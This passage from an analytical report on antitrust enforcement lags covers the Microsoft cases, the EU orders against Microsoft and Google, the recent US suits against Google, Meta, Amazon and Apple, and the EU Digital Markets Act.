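Software companies wrote programs for MS-DOS first because it had the most users, and the many programs attracted more users. In 1985, Microsoft introduced Windows, which let people use a mouse instead of typing commands. Early versions did poorly, but Windows 3.0 was a great success in 1990, partly because it could also run MS-DOS programs. The government said in the complaint published with the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment and Competitive Impact Statement* (1994) that Microsoft had held monopoly power since at least the mid-1980s, with a market share consistently above 70 percent.

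From 1988 Microsoft also persuaded major computer manufacturers to sign "per processor" licenses. A manufacturer with such a license paid Microsoft for every computer it sold with a certain type of chip, even if the computer ran a competitor's operating system. Suppose Microsoft's fee was $30 and a competitor charged $20. The manufacturer owed Microsoft $30 either way, so installing the competitor's system would have brought its total to $50 per computer. The competitor would have had to give its product away to match Microsoft on price. These licenses covered about 60 percent of Microsoft's MS-DOS sales to manufacturers in its 1993 fiscal year.

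### The first inquiry and the 1995 decree

The FTC began investigating Microsoft in 1990. In 1993 its commissioners split two to two on whether to file a complaint, and the agency suspended the inquiry. Anne Bingaman, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, took it up. On July 15, 1994, the department filed a complaint and a proposed consent decree.

The decree banned per-processor licenses and limited licenses to one year, which the manufacturer could renew for another. It also restricted the secrecy agreements that Microsoft could require from other software companies. Judge Stanley Sporkin of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to approve the decree. In his *Memorandum Opinion* of February 1995, he called it "significantly and substantially narrower" than the relief the complaint had requested, and he objected that the government would not tell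 him what it had investigated or found. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled in June that he had exceeded his authority. A different judge entered the decree on August 21, 1995.

The next dispute was over one clause of the decree. The clause prohibited Microsoft from making manufacturers license another product as a condition of getting its operating system, but added that this "shall not be construed to prohibit Microsoft from developing integrated products." It came out of a 1993 complaint to European officials by Novell, which sold a competitor to MS-DOS and accused Microsoft of using Windows to push manufacturers into taking MS-DOS as well. Scherer reports that a government draft had limited the exception to integrated products "which offer technological advantages," and that Microsoft got those words removed.

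### Netscape and Java

The decree dealt with how Microsoft had competed against other operating systems. By the time it took effect, Netscape's Navigator web browser posed a different kind of threat. Netscape had released a test version in November 1994, and the browser's use grew extremely fast in 1995.

An operating system gives programmers ready-made functions, such as drawing a box on the screen. Programs that use these functions usually run only on that system, and adapting them to another takes time and money. The Navigator browser was middleware, meaning that it ran on several operating systems and provided some functions of its own. If Navigator ever offered enough functions, programmers could write for it instead of for Windows, and customers could then choose another operating system without giving up their programs. Java, a programming language from Sun Microsystems, raised the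 same possibility because programs written in it were meant to run on any computer.

In June 1995, Microsoft allegedly offered to invest in Netscape if it would leave the browser market for Windows 95 to Microsoft. Netscape refused, and Microsoft then withheld technical information that Netscape needed until two months after Windows 95 went on sale. Microsoft had licensed another company's browser and turned it into Internet Explorer, which it gave away with Windows. It also threatened to take away computer manufacturers' discounts or Windows licenses if they favored Netscape's browser, Navigator. In March 1996, Microsoft agreed to include standard Java with Windows, but then changed its version so that programs written for it would not run on Sun's version.

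Some of these steps helped customers, since Explorer was free and Microsoft kept improving it. Their effect on Windows's dominance was much harder to see, because neither Navigator nor Java could yet replace an operating system.

### The injunction that failed

The press reported in August 1996 that Netscape had complained to the Justice Department. On October 20, 1997, the department asked a court to hold Microsoft in contempt of the 1995 decree and fine it $1 million a day for requiring manufacturers to take Explorer with Windows 95. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson found the decree too ambiguous for contempt, but on December 11 he issued a preliminary injunction. It barred Microsoft, while the case was pending, from requiring manufacturers to install its browser as a condition of licensing Windows 95 or any later version.

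The order had limited effect. Microsoft argued that Windows 95 would not work without Internet Explorer's code, and the two sides agreed that Microsoft could comply by letting computer manufacturers hide the browser's icon and main file. The code stayed on the computer, and other programs could still open the browser. Microsoft later told the appeals court that no manufacturer had tried to use the option.

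On June 23, 1998, the D.C. Circuit reversed the preliminary injunction in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation*. Microsoft had received no notice that the judge might issue one, and had prepared to defend itself against contempt, which involves different questions. The court also thought the government would probably lose on the meaning of the decree.

The department had argued that Explorer was a separate product because Microsoft distributed and advertised it separately. The court said that by this reasoning Windows 95 itself would have violated the decree, because it combined Windows with MS-DOS, even though the decree expressly allowed Windows 95. But Microsoft's interpretation was so broad that it would have permitted the bundling Novell had complained about. The court adopted its own test, which required an integrated product to offer advantages that buyers could not get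 by combining the parts themselves. This restored something close to the four words Microsoft had removed. But the court was reluctant to let judges oversee product design, and Microsoft (1998) pointed out in a press release that the ruling had recognized benefits from building the browser into Windows.

### The 1998 suit

The Justice Department and a group of states had filed a broader case on May 18, 1998, a month before an appeals court overturned the injunction. They relied on the Sherman Act instead of the decree and accused Microsoft of illegally protecting its operating system monopoly, attempting to monopolize browsers, and tying Explorer to Windows.

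To avoid another IBM case, Judge Jackson limited each side to 12 witnesses plus two for rebuttal, and had the witnesses submit their main testimony in writing. The trial started in October 1998, five months after the complaint, and took 76 days. The government had many emails in which Microsoft executives explained what they were doing to competitors and why.

In November 1999 Jackson found that Microsoft held more than 95 percent of the market for operating systems on computers with Intel-compatible chips. He accepted that bundling Explorer had improved browsers and made them cheaper, but he also found that Microsoft's treatment of Netscape and others had discouraged companies from developing anything that might threaten its main products. Almost four months of settlement talks failed. In April 2000 he ruled that Microsoft had broken the law, and on June 7 he ordered the company split into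 an operating system company and an applications company.

The applications company would have owned programs such as Word and Excel. Microsoft had made these only for its own systems and Apple's Macintosh. An independent owner might have sold them for other systems too, which would have made it easier for a competing operating system to attract customers.

The seven participating judges were unanimous in the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001). They upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained its operating system monopoly, though not every part of that finding. They rejected the claim that Microsoft had tried to monopolize the browser market and sent the tying claim back to the lower court. They also canceled the breakup order, in part because Judge Jackson had not held a hearing on the disputed evidence about remedies. He had also given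 secret interviews to reporters and publicly insulted Microsoft's executives, so they assigned the case to a different judge.

The court noted that three years from complaint to appeal was quick for such a large case. But more than six years had passed since the earliest conduct at issue, and "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry." The court warned that a conduct remedy might come too late, and that a breakup would have to restore competition in a market that had changed greatly and was still changing.

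The court also held that a company can break the law by suppressing a product that does not yet compete with its own. Microsoft had argued that the government contradicted itself by leaving middleware out of the operating system market while accusing Microsoft of protecting its monopoly from middleware. The judges found no contradiction because, although customers could not yet replace Windows with a browser, the Sherman Act is not limited to attacks on fully developed competitors. This matters for power that builds up gradually, because a dominant company can often remove a threat most easily while it is still small.

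The Bush administration, which took office in January 2001, dropped the tying claim and agreed to a settlement that November. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly approved it on November 1, 2002. Microsoft had to license Windows to manufacturers on published, nondiscriminatory terms. It could not punish them for installing competing software, and it had to disclose more of the technical information that such software needed to work with Windows. The settlement did not require Microsoft to remove Explorer or sell off any part of the company. Several states held out for stronger terms, with little success.

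If Microsoft became dominant around 1985, the recognition lag was about five years. For the 1995 decree, the action lag was four years and the remedy lag was one year. For the 2002 settlement, the action lag was eight years from the FTC's first inquiry, and the remedy lag was about four and a half. These lags are short compared with those for Standard Oil or AT&T, but they were long enough for Microsoft to take the browser market from Netscape.

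### Explorer's rise and decline

*U.S. v. Microsoft* (Ennis 2021) measures how browser use changed during the case. The court proceedings ended in November 2002, 75 months after Netscape's complaint was first reported in August 1996 and 61 months after the contempt petition. Over those 75 months, Internet Explorer's share of browser use in the United States rose from under 20 percent to over 90 percent. By 2012 it had fallen below 50 percent.

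No single public source covered the whole period, so Ennis combined several into one quarterly series from 1996 to 2012. The sources gave similar results where they overlapped, though they may not represent all users.

Ennis then used a breakpoint test to find out when the trend in Explorer's share changed. The test fits a line to the data and allows it to bend once:

Y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂(t − t*)D + u

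Here *t* is time, *t** is the date of the bend, and *D* is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. The slope is β₁ before the bend and β₁ + β₂ after it, and *u* is the variation the line doesn't explain. *Y* is the natural logarithm of *s*/(1 − *s*), where *s* is Explorer's share. A share of 20 percent becomes −1.39, 50 percent becomes 0, and 90 percent becomes 2.20. Unlike the share, which cannot exceed 100 percent, *Y* has no upper limit, so it is better suited to a straight line.

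Ennis first tested five dates from the case: the contempt petition, the 1998 complaint, the breakup order, its reversal on appeal, and the end of the settlement review. The F statistic, which measures how much the fit improves when the line can bend at a given date, was highest for the end of the settlement review. Ennis then tested every possible quarter, and the fourth quarter of 2002, when the case ended, gave the best fit. The quarters just before and after were also strong candidates.

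The result shows only that the trend changed at about the time the case ended. If a company's share rises for six years and then falls for ten, a test that allows one bend will tend to put the bend near the peak, whatever caused the fall. With over 90 percent of users, Explorer also had far more room to lose share than to gain it. Competitors such as Firefox, Safari and Google's Chrome could have taken users because they were better browsers. To separate these explanations, a study would need a comparison, such as a similar country where the settlement did not apply. Ennis says the tests were not meant to identify causes, though the paper also says the result may suggest that competition law is effective in the long run.

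Ennis also infers too much from the negative β₂, which the paper takes as ruling out a flat trend after 2002. A negative β₂ means only that the slope was lower after 2002 than before. The share falls only if β₁ + β₂ is below zero. If β₁ were 0.10, a β₂ of −0.10 would make the later trend flat, and a β₂ of −0.04 would mean the share was still rising. The data do show a fall, but the sign of β₂ does not establish it.

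The trend did not change after Jackson's findings in 1999, when Microsoft could already see that it might lose. This fits the idea that the settlement mattered. Ennis suggests that a company may not abandon conduct central to its strategy until the outcome is certain. If so, a pending suit has little effect on the market.

This makes the failed injunction look important. In the 53 months between its reversal in June 1998 and the end of the case, Explorer's share rose from about 45 percent to over 90 percent. Ennis thinks the share would probably have grown more slowly if the injunction had survived. But the order, which let manufacturers hide an icon and which none of them seemed to want, might not have slowed that growth much. An early order can also do harm if the company turns out to have done nothing wrong. Here, customers were getting a free browser, while Netscape charged its corporate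 customers.

### The European order

The European Commission's case covered different products. In May 1999, while the American case was in progress, Microsoft built Windows Media Player into Windows, having previously supplied it separately. Competitors also complained that Microsoft's server software worked better with Windows because Microsoft kept some technical details secret.

In 2004 the Commission ordered Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without its media player and to disclose much more technical information than the American courts had required. Microsoft asked to postpone these measures until its appeals were over, which could have taken years, but a European court refused that December. Scherer, who describes the case, was a witness in it for RealNetworks, which made competing media software.

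Europe's order went further than the American settlement, which let Microsoft keep bundling its products. But it came five years after Microsoft bundled its media player with Windows, and Microsoft could keep selling the version that included it. Refusing to postpone the order may have helped more than any of its terms, because it kept the appeals from adding to the delay.

### What the American case achieved

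Scherer concludes that the American case "achieved little or nothing in the end." The economist Carl Shapiro similarly judged in 2009 that the settlement had stopped Microsoft from repeating its illegal conduct but had done nothing significant to restore competition. The Colorado Attorney General's speech *Lessons from Microsoft* (2025) quotes Shapiro's assessment. Colorado was then seeking a breakup of Google, so it had a reason to emphasize the weakness of milder remedies.

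Melugin also thinks the case achieved little, but on the grounds that it was unnecessary. Melugin argues that online search, advertising, social media and mobile devices made the contest over desktop browsers unimportant, and that none of them depended on a lawsuit. This is a reasonable account of how Microsoft lost its central position in computing, but it does not show that Microsoft would have left the new companies alone if the government had never sued.

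Supporters of the case often argue that it made room for Google. In late 2002 most Americans who used Google reached it through Internet Explorer, usually on a computer running Windows. Microsoft could have steered them to its own search service or put pressure on manufacturers that promoted Google. But the company had been through years of litigation and officials were monitoring its compliance, so it had good reason to be careful.

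This is plausible but hard to test, because it depends on what Microsoft would otherwise have done. The settlement was mainly about middleware, so any protection it gave a search engine probably came more from Microsoft's general caution than from a particular term. Google also had a popular product and might have succeeded anyway. The argument that the case influenced later law is stronger. Hylton (2015), in *Microsoft after Fifteen Years*, expected the 2001 ruling to become more significant over time, including outside the United States. Colorado's attorney general describes the state's suit against Google as an application of the ruling's principles.

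Netscape gained almost nothing from this. When the settlement took effect, Navigator and all the other competing browsers combined accounted for less than a tenth of American browser use.

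## Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, 2010 to 2026

In 2002, the year a judge approved the Microsoft settlement, Apple agreed to offer Google's search engine in its Safari browser. Google was not the default and shared no revenue with Apple. In 2005, Apple made Google the default in return for a share of the advertising revenue. That contract became central to the first big American monopolization trial since Microsoft's.

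The Justice Department sued Google over search in 2020 and over advertising technology in 2023. The FTC sued Meta in 2020 and Amazon in 2023, and the Justice Department sued Apple in 2024. By early December 2026 the government had won both Google cases at trial and lost the one against Meta, and no judge had ordered any of the four companies to sell anything.

### Paying to be the default

A browser's default search engine handles whatever people type into the address bar, unless they choose a different one. Apple and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, have no search engine of their own, so they sell the default position. Google and Apple signed the current version of their contract in 2016 and renewed it in 2021 through 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). Mozilla sold Google the Firefox default for ten years, switched to Yahoo in 2014, and returned to Google after users complained (PPC Land, 2026). Google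 also gives phone manufacturers a free license to some of its apps if they preinstall Chrome and a search box on the home screen. It separately pays manufacturers and wireless carriers to promote its search engine.

Google paid Apple $1 billion in 2014 and about $20 billion in 2022. It paid all its partners a total of over $26 billion in 2021, according to Quimbee's case summary, *United States v. Google LLC*.

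Sharing revenue with a browser company is an ordinary business deal, but Google already handled about 80 percent of US searches by 2009, and at that size it could make offers that no competitor could match. Suppose the searches in one browser earn Google $100 million a year, and it passes on 36 percent, the rate a Google witness disclosed for Apple. The browser company receives $36 million. If it switches to a rival, some users will go back to Google, so the rival keeps perhaps 60 percent of the searches. If the rival also earns half as much from each search, its revenue is $30 million, which is less than Google's payment even if the rival hands over all of it.

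Microsoft offered Apple all of the advertising revenue from Bing, its search engine. The trial judge found there was "no price that Microsoft could ever offer" that would have made switching to Bing more profitable for Apple.

Google treats this finding as proof that it had the better product, while the government treats it as evidence of a barrier to entry. Both can be right, because contracts that send most searches to one company also give it most of the user data that keeps its results better than its rivals'.

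### The inquiry that closed in 2013

The FTC began investigating Google in 2011. If Google's dominance dates from about 2007, when its share of US searches passed half, the recognition lag was around four years.

The inquiry dealt largely with search bias, the complaint that Google favored its own shopping, travel and local services in its results. In January 2013 the commissioners voted unanimously to close that part of the case. They thought Google could plausibly explain the changes to its results page as improvements for users. Google promised to drop some other practices, such as copying reviews from competitors' websites.

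An FTC staff memo from August 2012, which the agency later released by mistake, recommended suing Google over several practices, including contracts that limited websites' use of competing search engines. It did not recommend suing over search bias. Three commissioners said in 2015 that closing the case matched the recommendations of the agency's main bureaus. Google's default search contracts remained in place, and most of the growth in its payments to Apple came after the FTC closed its inquiry.

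### The search suit and Google's answers

The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google on October 20, 2020. According to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, the complaint accused Google of signing agreements that barred preinstalling a competing search service on phones, and of forcing manufacturers to put its search apps in the best locations. A larger group of states filed a similar case. Judge Amit Mehta held a trial in 2023 and ruled on August 5, 2024, that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in search text ads.

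He also found that Google's text ads had become worse as well as more expensive. The Department of Justice's slides for the case, *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, quote his finding that advertisers received less information about the searches that triggered their ads. Advertisers could also no longer opt out of keyword matching, in which Google shows an ad for searches that only resemble the ones the advertiser chose.

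Google's appeal accepts most of the facts and argues that they should have led to a different result:

| Google's argument | The finding it answers |
|---|---|
| Apple and Mozilla chose Google because it was the best search engine and earned them the most money. | Google was the best, but its contracts still closed off about half of the market to competitors. |
| The contracts were not exclusive. Users could change the default, and Apple also sold bookmark placement to Bing and Yahoo. | They were exclusive in practice, because users overwhelmingly searched through the default. |
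| Amazon, Expedia and Yelp belong in the market because people use them for the same commercial searches. | These companies answer searches on particular subjects and attract users in other ways, so they are outside the general search market. |
| A court must first decide that conduct is improper, and only then ask whether it helped preserve a monopoly. | The contracts reasonably appeared capable of contributing significantly to Google's monopoly. |

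Google has some good evidence that defaults don't fully determine which search engine people use. Windows computers come with Microsoft's Edge browser, which uses Bing by default, yet Google handles 80 percent of searches on them, largely because people download Chrome. But Google spent $26 billion on defaults in a single year, which would be hard to explain if they mattered little.

The argument about the legal test may be the most dangerous for the government. Appeals judges overturn a trial judge's factual findings only when they are clearly wrong, but they decide questions of law afresh. If they agree that Mehta used the wrong test, they could overturn his ruling against Google even if they accept his factual findings.

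### How chatbots changed the remedy

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two years after the government sued Google. No witness at the 2023 trial called AI chatbots a near-term threat to search engines, but chatbots were a main subject of the remedies hearing in spring 2025. Eddy Cue, the Apple executive in charge of the Google contract, testified that searches in Safari had fallen in April for the first time, and attributed this to AI.

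The government wanted Google to sell Chrome and stop paying for default placement. On September 2, 2025, Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to order either. He reasoned that Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restrictions, and that a payment ban would cause "crippling" harm to some companies that relied on the money. He also saw less need for the court to restructure the market because AI companies had the capital and technology to challenge Google in a way that older search engines did not.

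But chatbots also made the order broader. The ban on exclusive contracts covers Google's Gemini chatbot as well as its search engine and browser. AI companies that plan to compete in search can qualify for the help that Google must give its rivals. This includes a one-time disclosure of data from Google's search index (its database of web pages) and regular data on which results people click and how long they hover over them. Google must also supply qualifying companies with search results and text ads for five years. The final judgment of December 2025 limited default contracts to one year at a time.

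Google objects that chatbots didn't exist when it signed the disputed contracts, and that nobody has accused it of monopolizing the chatbot market. Its brief cites a finding that OpenAI's reported share of that market was about 85 percent. The objection is reasonable about past harm, since the contracts cannot have excluded products that didn't exist yet, but it is weaker about restoring competition. If AI companies are the most likely challengers to Google, and that was a reason to let it keep Chrome, it makes sense to include them in the help the court ordered for Google's rivals.

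Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, argues that Mehta's prediction has already failed and that AI is strengthening Google's position in search. A year is a short time to judge the prediction, but if Montoya is right, the judge passed up stronger measures because he expected competition that has not arrived. Courts take this risk whenever they rely on a new technology to help restore competition.

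### The appeals over search

Google filed its notice of appeal on January 16, 2026. In *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (Mulholland, 2026), the company objects that sharing data would put users' privacy at risk and discourage competitors from building their own products. The government and the states filed their own notices on February 3 (Bloomberg, *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026).

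Most of the judgment took effect that day and will last six years. The action lag, from the FTC's inquiry to the suit, was therefore about nine years, and the remedy lag was a little over five. But the data-sharing terms were not ready. Mehta denied Google's request to pause them partly because the license terms, the privacy safeguards and the list of eligible competitors were still "far from established." Google has since complained to the court that the enforcers want measures beyond its order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

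In their appeal, the enforcers ask the D.C. Circuit to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the ruling that lets Google keep sharing revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), which summarizes their July brief. The states warn that Google will otherwise remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct." Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for oral argument as soon as December 9, 2026. The appeals were still pending on December 5, more than six years after the government sued.

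### Advertising technology

The second case against Google concerns the systems that fill advertising space on websites. When someone opens a news page, the publisher's ad server offers the empty space to one or more exchanges. Each exchange collects bids from the tools that advertisers use, and the winning ad appears as the page loads. Google owns a leading product at every stage: the ad server DFP, the exchange AdX, and the advertiser tool AdWords.

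Google bought much of this business. It bought DoubleClick, the company behind DFP, in 2008, after the FTC reviewed and allowed the deal. In 2011 it bought AdMeld, which helped publishers manage bids from different sources.

The government sued in January 2023, and Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled on April 17, 2025, that Google had monopolized the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges and had illegally tied its ad server, DFP, to its exchange, AdX. Publishers needed AdX to get bids from AdWords advertisers, and they needed DFP to get AdX's bids in real time. Brinkema did not find the purchases themselves illegal. She also rejected a claim about advertiser ad networks (National Law Review, *Judge Leans Away From Breakup During Closing Arguments*, 2025).

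Google used its position to let AdX see the best bid from competing exchanges before making its own, a policy known as Last Look. Suppose a competitor bid $2.00 and an advertiser on AdX was willing to pay up to $3.00. Without seeing the other bid, that advertiser might have offered $2.60 to be safe. With Last Look, AdX could win at $2.01, and the publisher would get 59 cents less. Google eventually dropped the policy, but Montoya notes that the government presented evidence that Google replaced abandoned policies with new ones that also favored its own products.

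### Why the judge refused a breakup

The government proposed that Google sell AdX, release DFP's auction software as open source, and possibly sell the rest of DFP later. Brinkema rejected all of this on September 2, 2026. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* reports that she called divestiture "neither realistic nor needed" in an opinion unsealed two weeks later.

Montoya gives complexity as one reason. Google had argued that the exchange was too tightly integrated with its other products to separate. Eighteen years of combined engineering had removed much of the boundary that still existed between Google and DoubleClick in 2008. Google's exchange and ad server also handled video and mobile app ads, which were not part of the monopoly finding but would have been included in a sale.

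Brinkema also criticized the government for not having found a buyer. Interested companies had testified, but none would commit to a purchase before examining the business. Montoya thinks this criticism is unfair, since companies normally examine a business before acquiring it.

Another reason was that courts don't usually order divestiture for illegal tying. That reason applies to only part of the case, because Brinkema had also found that Google illegally acquired and maintained two monopolies.

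The likely delay weighed heavily in Brinkema's decision on whether to break up Google's ad technology business. At closing arguments in November 2025, she pointed out that Google would almost certainly appeal and that a forced sale would probably not be enforceable until the appeals ended (PPC Land's *Judge signals skepticism of Google ad tech breakup at closing arguments*). In her opinion she added that "imminent industry disruptions caused by AI" could overtake a long breakup, although she accepted that AI had so far changed ad technology less than search. The Department of Justice (2025) had instead argued in its brief that AI would probably increase Google's advantages.

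Finally, she thought that rules on conduct could do the same job as a divestiture. Google had pointed out in its brief that the government's lead economist agreed a divestiture would be unnecessary if such rules were well designed and enforced. Google's record of replacing one policy with another gave some reason to doubt that this condition would be met.

Digiday makes a good objection to the reasoning about speed. If nobody can predict the market three years ahead, a monitor will also struggle to police it in real time. Another problem with this reasoning is that a company can benefit from delay even when it loses, because the argument against a breakup gets stronger the longer officials take to sue and the longer the case lasts.

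Under the order, DFP must work with competing exchanges on the same terms as AdX, and AdX must send real-time bids to competing ad servers. Google must also connect both products to Prebid, open-source software that publishers use to collect bids from several exchanges. AdWords may not favor Google's own exchange. These obligations last six years, not the fifteen the government wanted, and don't cover DV360, the tool large advertisers use.

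The threat of a breakup led Google to offer concessions. The Department of Justice (2026) says Google's executives kept offering new ones while they were testifying, and that the company added more after the trial.

The European Commission has taken a different view of the same conduct. It fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025, and *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Commission's position that only selling part of the business would solve the problem.

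Google is appealing in the American case. Publishers with damages claims in New York have asked the judge there not to delay their trial during the appeal, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*. The Justice Department said in September that it was reviewing its options, which left open the possibility of its own appeal.

### Google Shopping in Europe

European officials ruled much earlier on the search bias complaints that the FTC had dropped. Foundem, a small British price-comparison site, complained to the European Commission in 2009, and the Commission opened a formal investigation in November 2010. It negotiated with Google for much of 2012 to 2014, but three rounds of settlement offers failed. A new competition commissioner brought formal charges in April 2015.

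In June 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion. It found that Google had placed its own comparison service in a prominent box at the top of the results while its algorithms pushed competing services down. On average, even the highest-ranked competitor appeared only on the fourth page, while the first page received about 95 percent of clicks on ordinary results. After certain demotions, traffic to some competitors fell by 85 percent in Britain and by up to 92 percent in Germany.

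Google answered that the boxes helped shoppers and that the Commission had ignored competition from Amazon and eBay. The Commission replied that people bought goods on those sites, while comparison services helped them decide where to buy. Google also argued that a company normally has to share its facilities only when competitors cannot do business without them. The European courts held that this test did not apply, because Google had opened its results page to everyone and then treated its own service differently. The General Court upheld most of the decision in November 2021, and the Court of Justice rejected Google's final appeal on September 10, 2024.

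The case took almost fourteen years, including seven years of appeals, but Google had to comply from September 2017, while the appeals were pending. The Commission can issue an order itself and defend it in court afterward, while the American agencies must usually win a trial first. If the formal charges count as the equivalent of a suit, the action lag was about four and a half years and the remedy lag about two and a half.

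Acting sooner did not guarantee a better result. The European Commission told Google to treat competing services the same as its own and let the company decide how. Google opened the shopping box to other comparison services, which had to bid against Google's own service for places in it. Many of them complained that the bidding took most of their profit. Foundem had closed in 2016, the year before the decision.

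The Commission and the FTC looked at broadly the same conduct and disagreed about whether it was illegal. European law gives a dominant company a special responsibility not to distort competition, so Google had to justify treating its own service better. The FTC asked whether the changes could have improved the product, and decided that they could. In 2022 the European Union passed the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for large platforms in advance, partly because cases like this were slow.

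### Meta's purchases

In April 2012 Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, agreed to buy the photo-sharing app Instagram for $1 billion. Instagram had 13 employees, about 30 million users and no revenue. The FTC investigated for four months and let the deal proceed. Britain's Office of Fair Trading also cleared it and did not think Instagram was especially well placed to compete with Facebook in the near future.

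Facebook bought the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014 for about $19 billion. It told the European Commission that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services, but it began matching them in 2016. The Commission fined it €110 million for giving misleading information but left its approval of the purchase in place.

Officials reviewed Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp in advance, but they had to predict what the two companies might become. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a 2008 email that "it is better to buy than compete," and in 2012 he discussed by email buying companies like Instagram to neutralize potential competitors. These emails became central to the FTC's case.

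The FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and a group of 46 states filed a parallel suit. In 2021, Judge James Boasberg dismissed the states' challenge to the purchases because they had waited too long to sue, and the D.C. Circuit agreed in 2023. That defense does not apply to the federal government, so the FTC could continue.

### A monopoly at the time of trial

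Delay also hurt the FTC because the agency had to prove a current monopoly. It had sued under a provision that lets it seek an injunction when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, and Boasberg took the present tense literally.

The FTC argued that Meta competed mainly in a narrow market for apps people use to keep up with friends and family. Meta replied that it competed for attention with TikTok and YouTube, and in November 2025 Judge Boasberg agreed. He found that looking at friends' posts made up only 17 percent of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7 percent of the time they spent on Instagram. Most of the rest went to videos and other posts from strangers, much like what people watch on TikTok. When TikTok was briefly unavailable in the United States in January 2025, many of its users turned to Meta's apps and YouTube.

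The test makes a late suit difficult to win because the market keeps changing while the case goes on. The Meta case took almost five years from complaint to judgment. TikTok launched in its current form in the United States in August 2018. To get a judgment before then on the same timetable, the FTC would have had to sue in 2013, the year before Facebook bought WhatsApp.

A company can also keep what it earned in the meantime. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the provision the FTC was using does not let the agency recover money. If a purchase brings a company an extra $1 billion a year for eight years before strong competition arrives, the FTC can neither undo the purchase under this test nor collect the $8 billion. Private plaintiffs can seek damages, but they normally have only four years to sue.

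Meta's defenders argue that this is how an injunction should work. The Supreme Court said in 1952 that the sole purpose of an injunction suit is to prevent future violations. If Meta has no monopoly, breaking it up would disrupt services that billions of people use without solving any present problem. Meta spent years developing Instagram and WhatsApp after officials had let it buy them, and companies would invest less in what they acquire if an agency could easily change its mind a decade later. TikTok's rise fits the Chicago school's view that markets often correct themselves before a court can. Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law* reports that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and others have asked the D.C. Circuit not to revive the case.

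These are strong reasons not to break up a company that faces real competition, but they are a weaker defense of the original purchases. TikTok's success means Meta has at least one serious competitor, but an independent Instagram might have been another. The test also gives a company that has bought a competitor a good reason to prolong the case, since each year increases the chance that someone else will enter the market.

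The ruling interprets the FTC's statute, so it does not automatically apply to the Justice Department, which sues under the Sherman Act. The FTC's appeal was still pending in early December 2026. Unless the agency wins, there will be no remedy in the Meta case and therefore no remedy lag to measure.

### The Amazon and Apple suits

Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts three failed attempts by the federal agencies to break up large technology companies, with the Amazon and Apple trials still to come.

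The FTC and 17 states sued Amazon on September 26, 2023, four years after the agency began investigating. They say Amazon hides or demotes offers from sellers who charge less on other websites, which discourages those sellers from cutting prices anywhere. They also say sellers effectively have to buy Amazon's warehousing and delivery services to qualify for Prime, its membership program. Amazon says it is only declining to promote bad deals, that sellers choose its delivery service because it is good, and that the FTC's market definition leaves out most of the stores Amazon competes with. The court has not yet decided who is right. Judge John Chun let most of the case proceed in 2024, saying he could not weigh the claimed benefits to customers at that stage. The trial is set for February 2027, and he will deal with remedies separately if Amazon loses.

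The Justice Department and a group of states sued Apple on March 21, 2024, also after an investigation that began in 2019. Their theory resembles the one about Netscape. They say Apple restricted products that would make it easier to leave the iPhone, such as cloud gaming apps, digital wallets and smartwatches that work with any phone. They also say Apple receives over 65 percent of US smartphone revenue. Apple says that its restrictions protect privacy and security, that it faces strong competition from Samsung and Google, and that the law does not require it to help competitors. Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss the case on June 30, 2025, finding that the government had plausibly alleged both monopoly power and harmful conduct. The case had not gone to trial by late 2026.

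## Rules set in advance, and regulators' first look at AI companies

The European Commission investigated Google's shopping results for almost seven years before it ordered any change. Delays like that led several governments to try rules set in advance, which bind named large companies without proof of a violation in each case. The companies must comply from a fixed date, and a regulator that suspects a breach does not have to define a market or show that the conduct harmed competition.

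### The Digital Markets Act

The European Union's version is the Digital Markets Act (DMA). It applies to "gatekeepers," companies whose services many businesses need in order to reach customers. The act lists ten types of service, including search engines, social networks, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing.

The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes tests of size, reach and durability. The company must offer the same service in at least three member countries, and must have had either EU revenue of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. The service must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years.

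A company that passes the thresholds has two months to tell the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it. The duties begin six months after designation. After a market investigation, the Commission can also designate a company that misses the thresholds, or impose a shorter list of duties on one that does not yet have a lasting position but will foreseeably gain one soon. This last power resembles the Clayton Act, which aims to stop monopolies while they are still forming. The Commission did not use it for any of the seven gatekeepers it had named by April 2026: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft.

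Gatekeepers may not rank their own services above competitors' or combine people's data across services without consent. They must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, let users remove preinstalled apps, and give competing search engines access to search data on fair terms. They must also tell the Commission about every technology company they plan to buy, however small, though the Commission gains no new power to block the purchase.

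Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide revenue, or 20 percent for a repeated violation. Three violations within eight years can lead to a breakup or a temporary ban on acquisitions.

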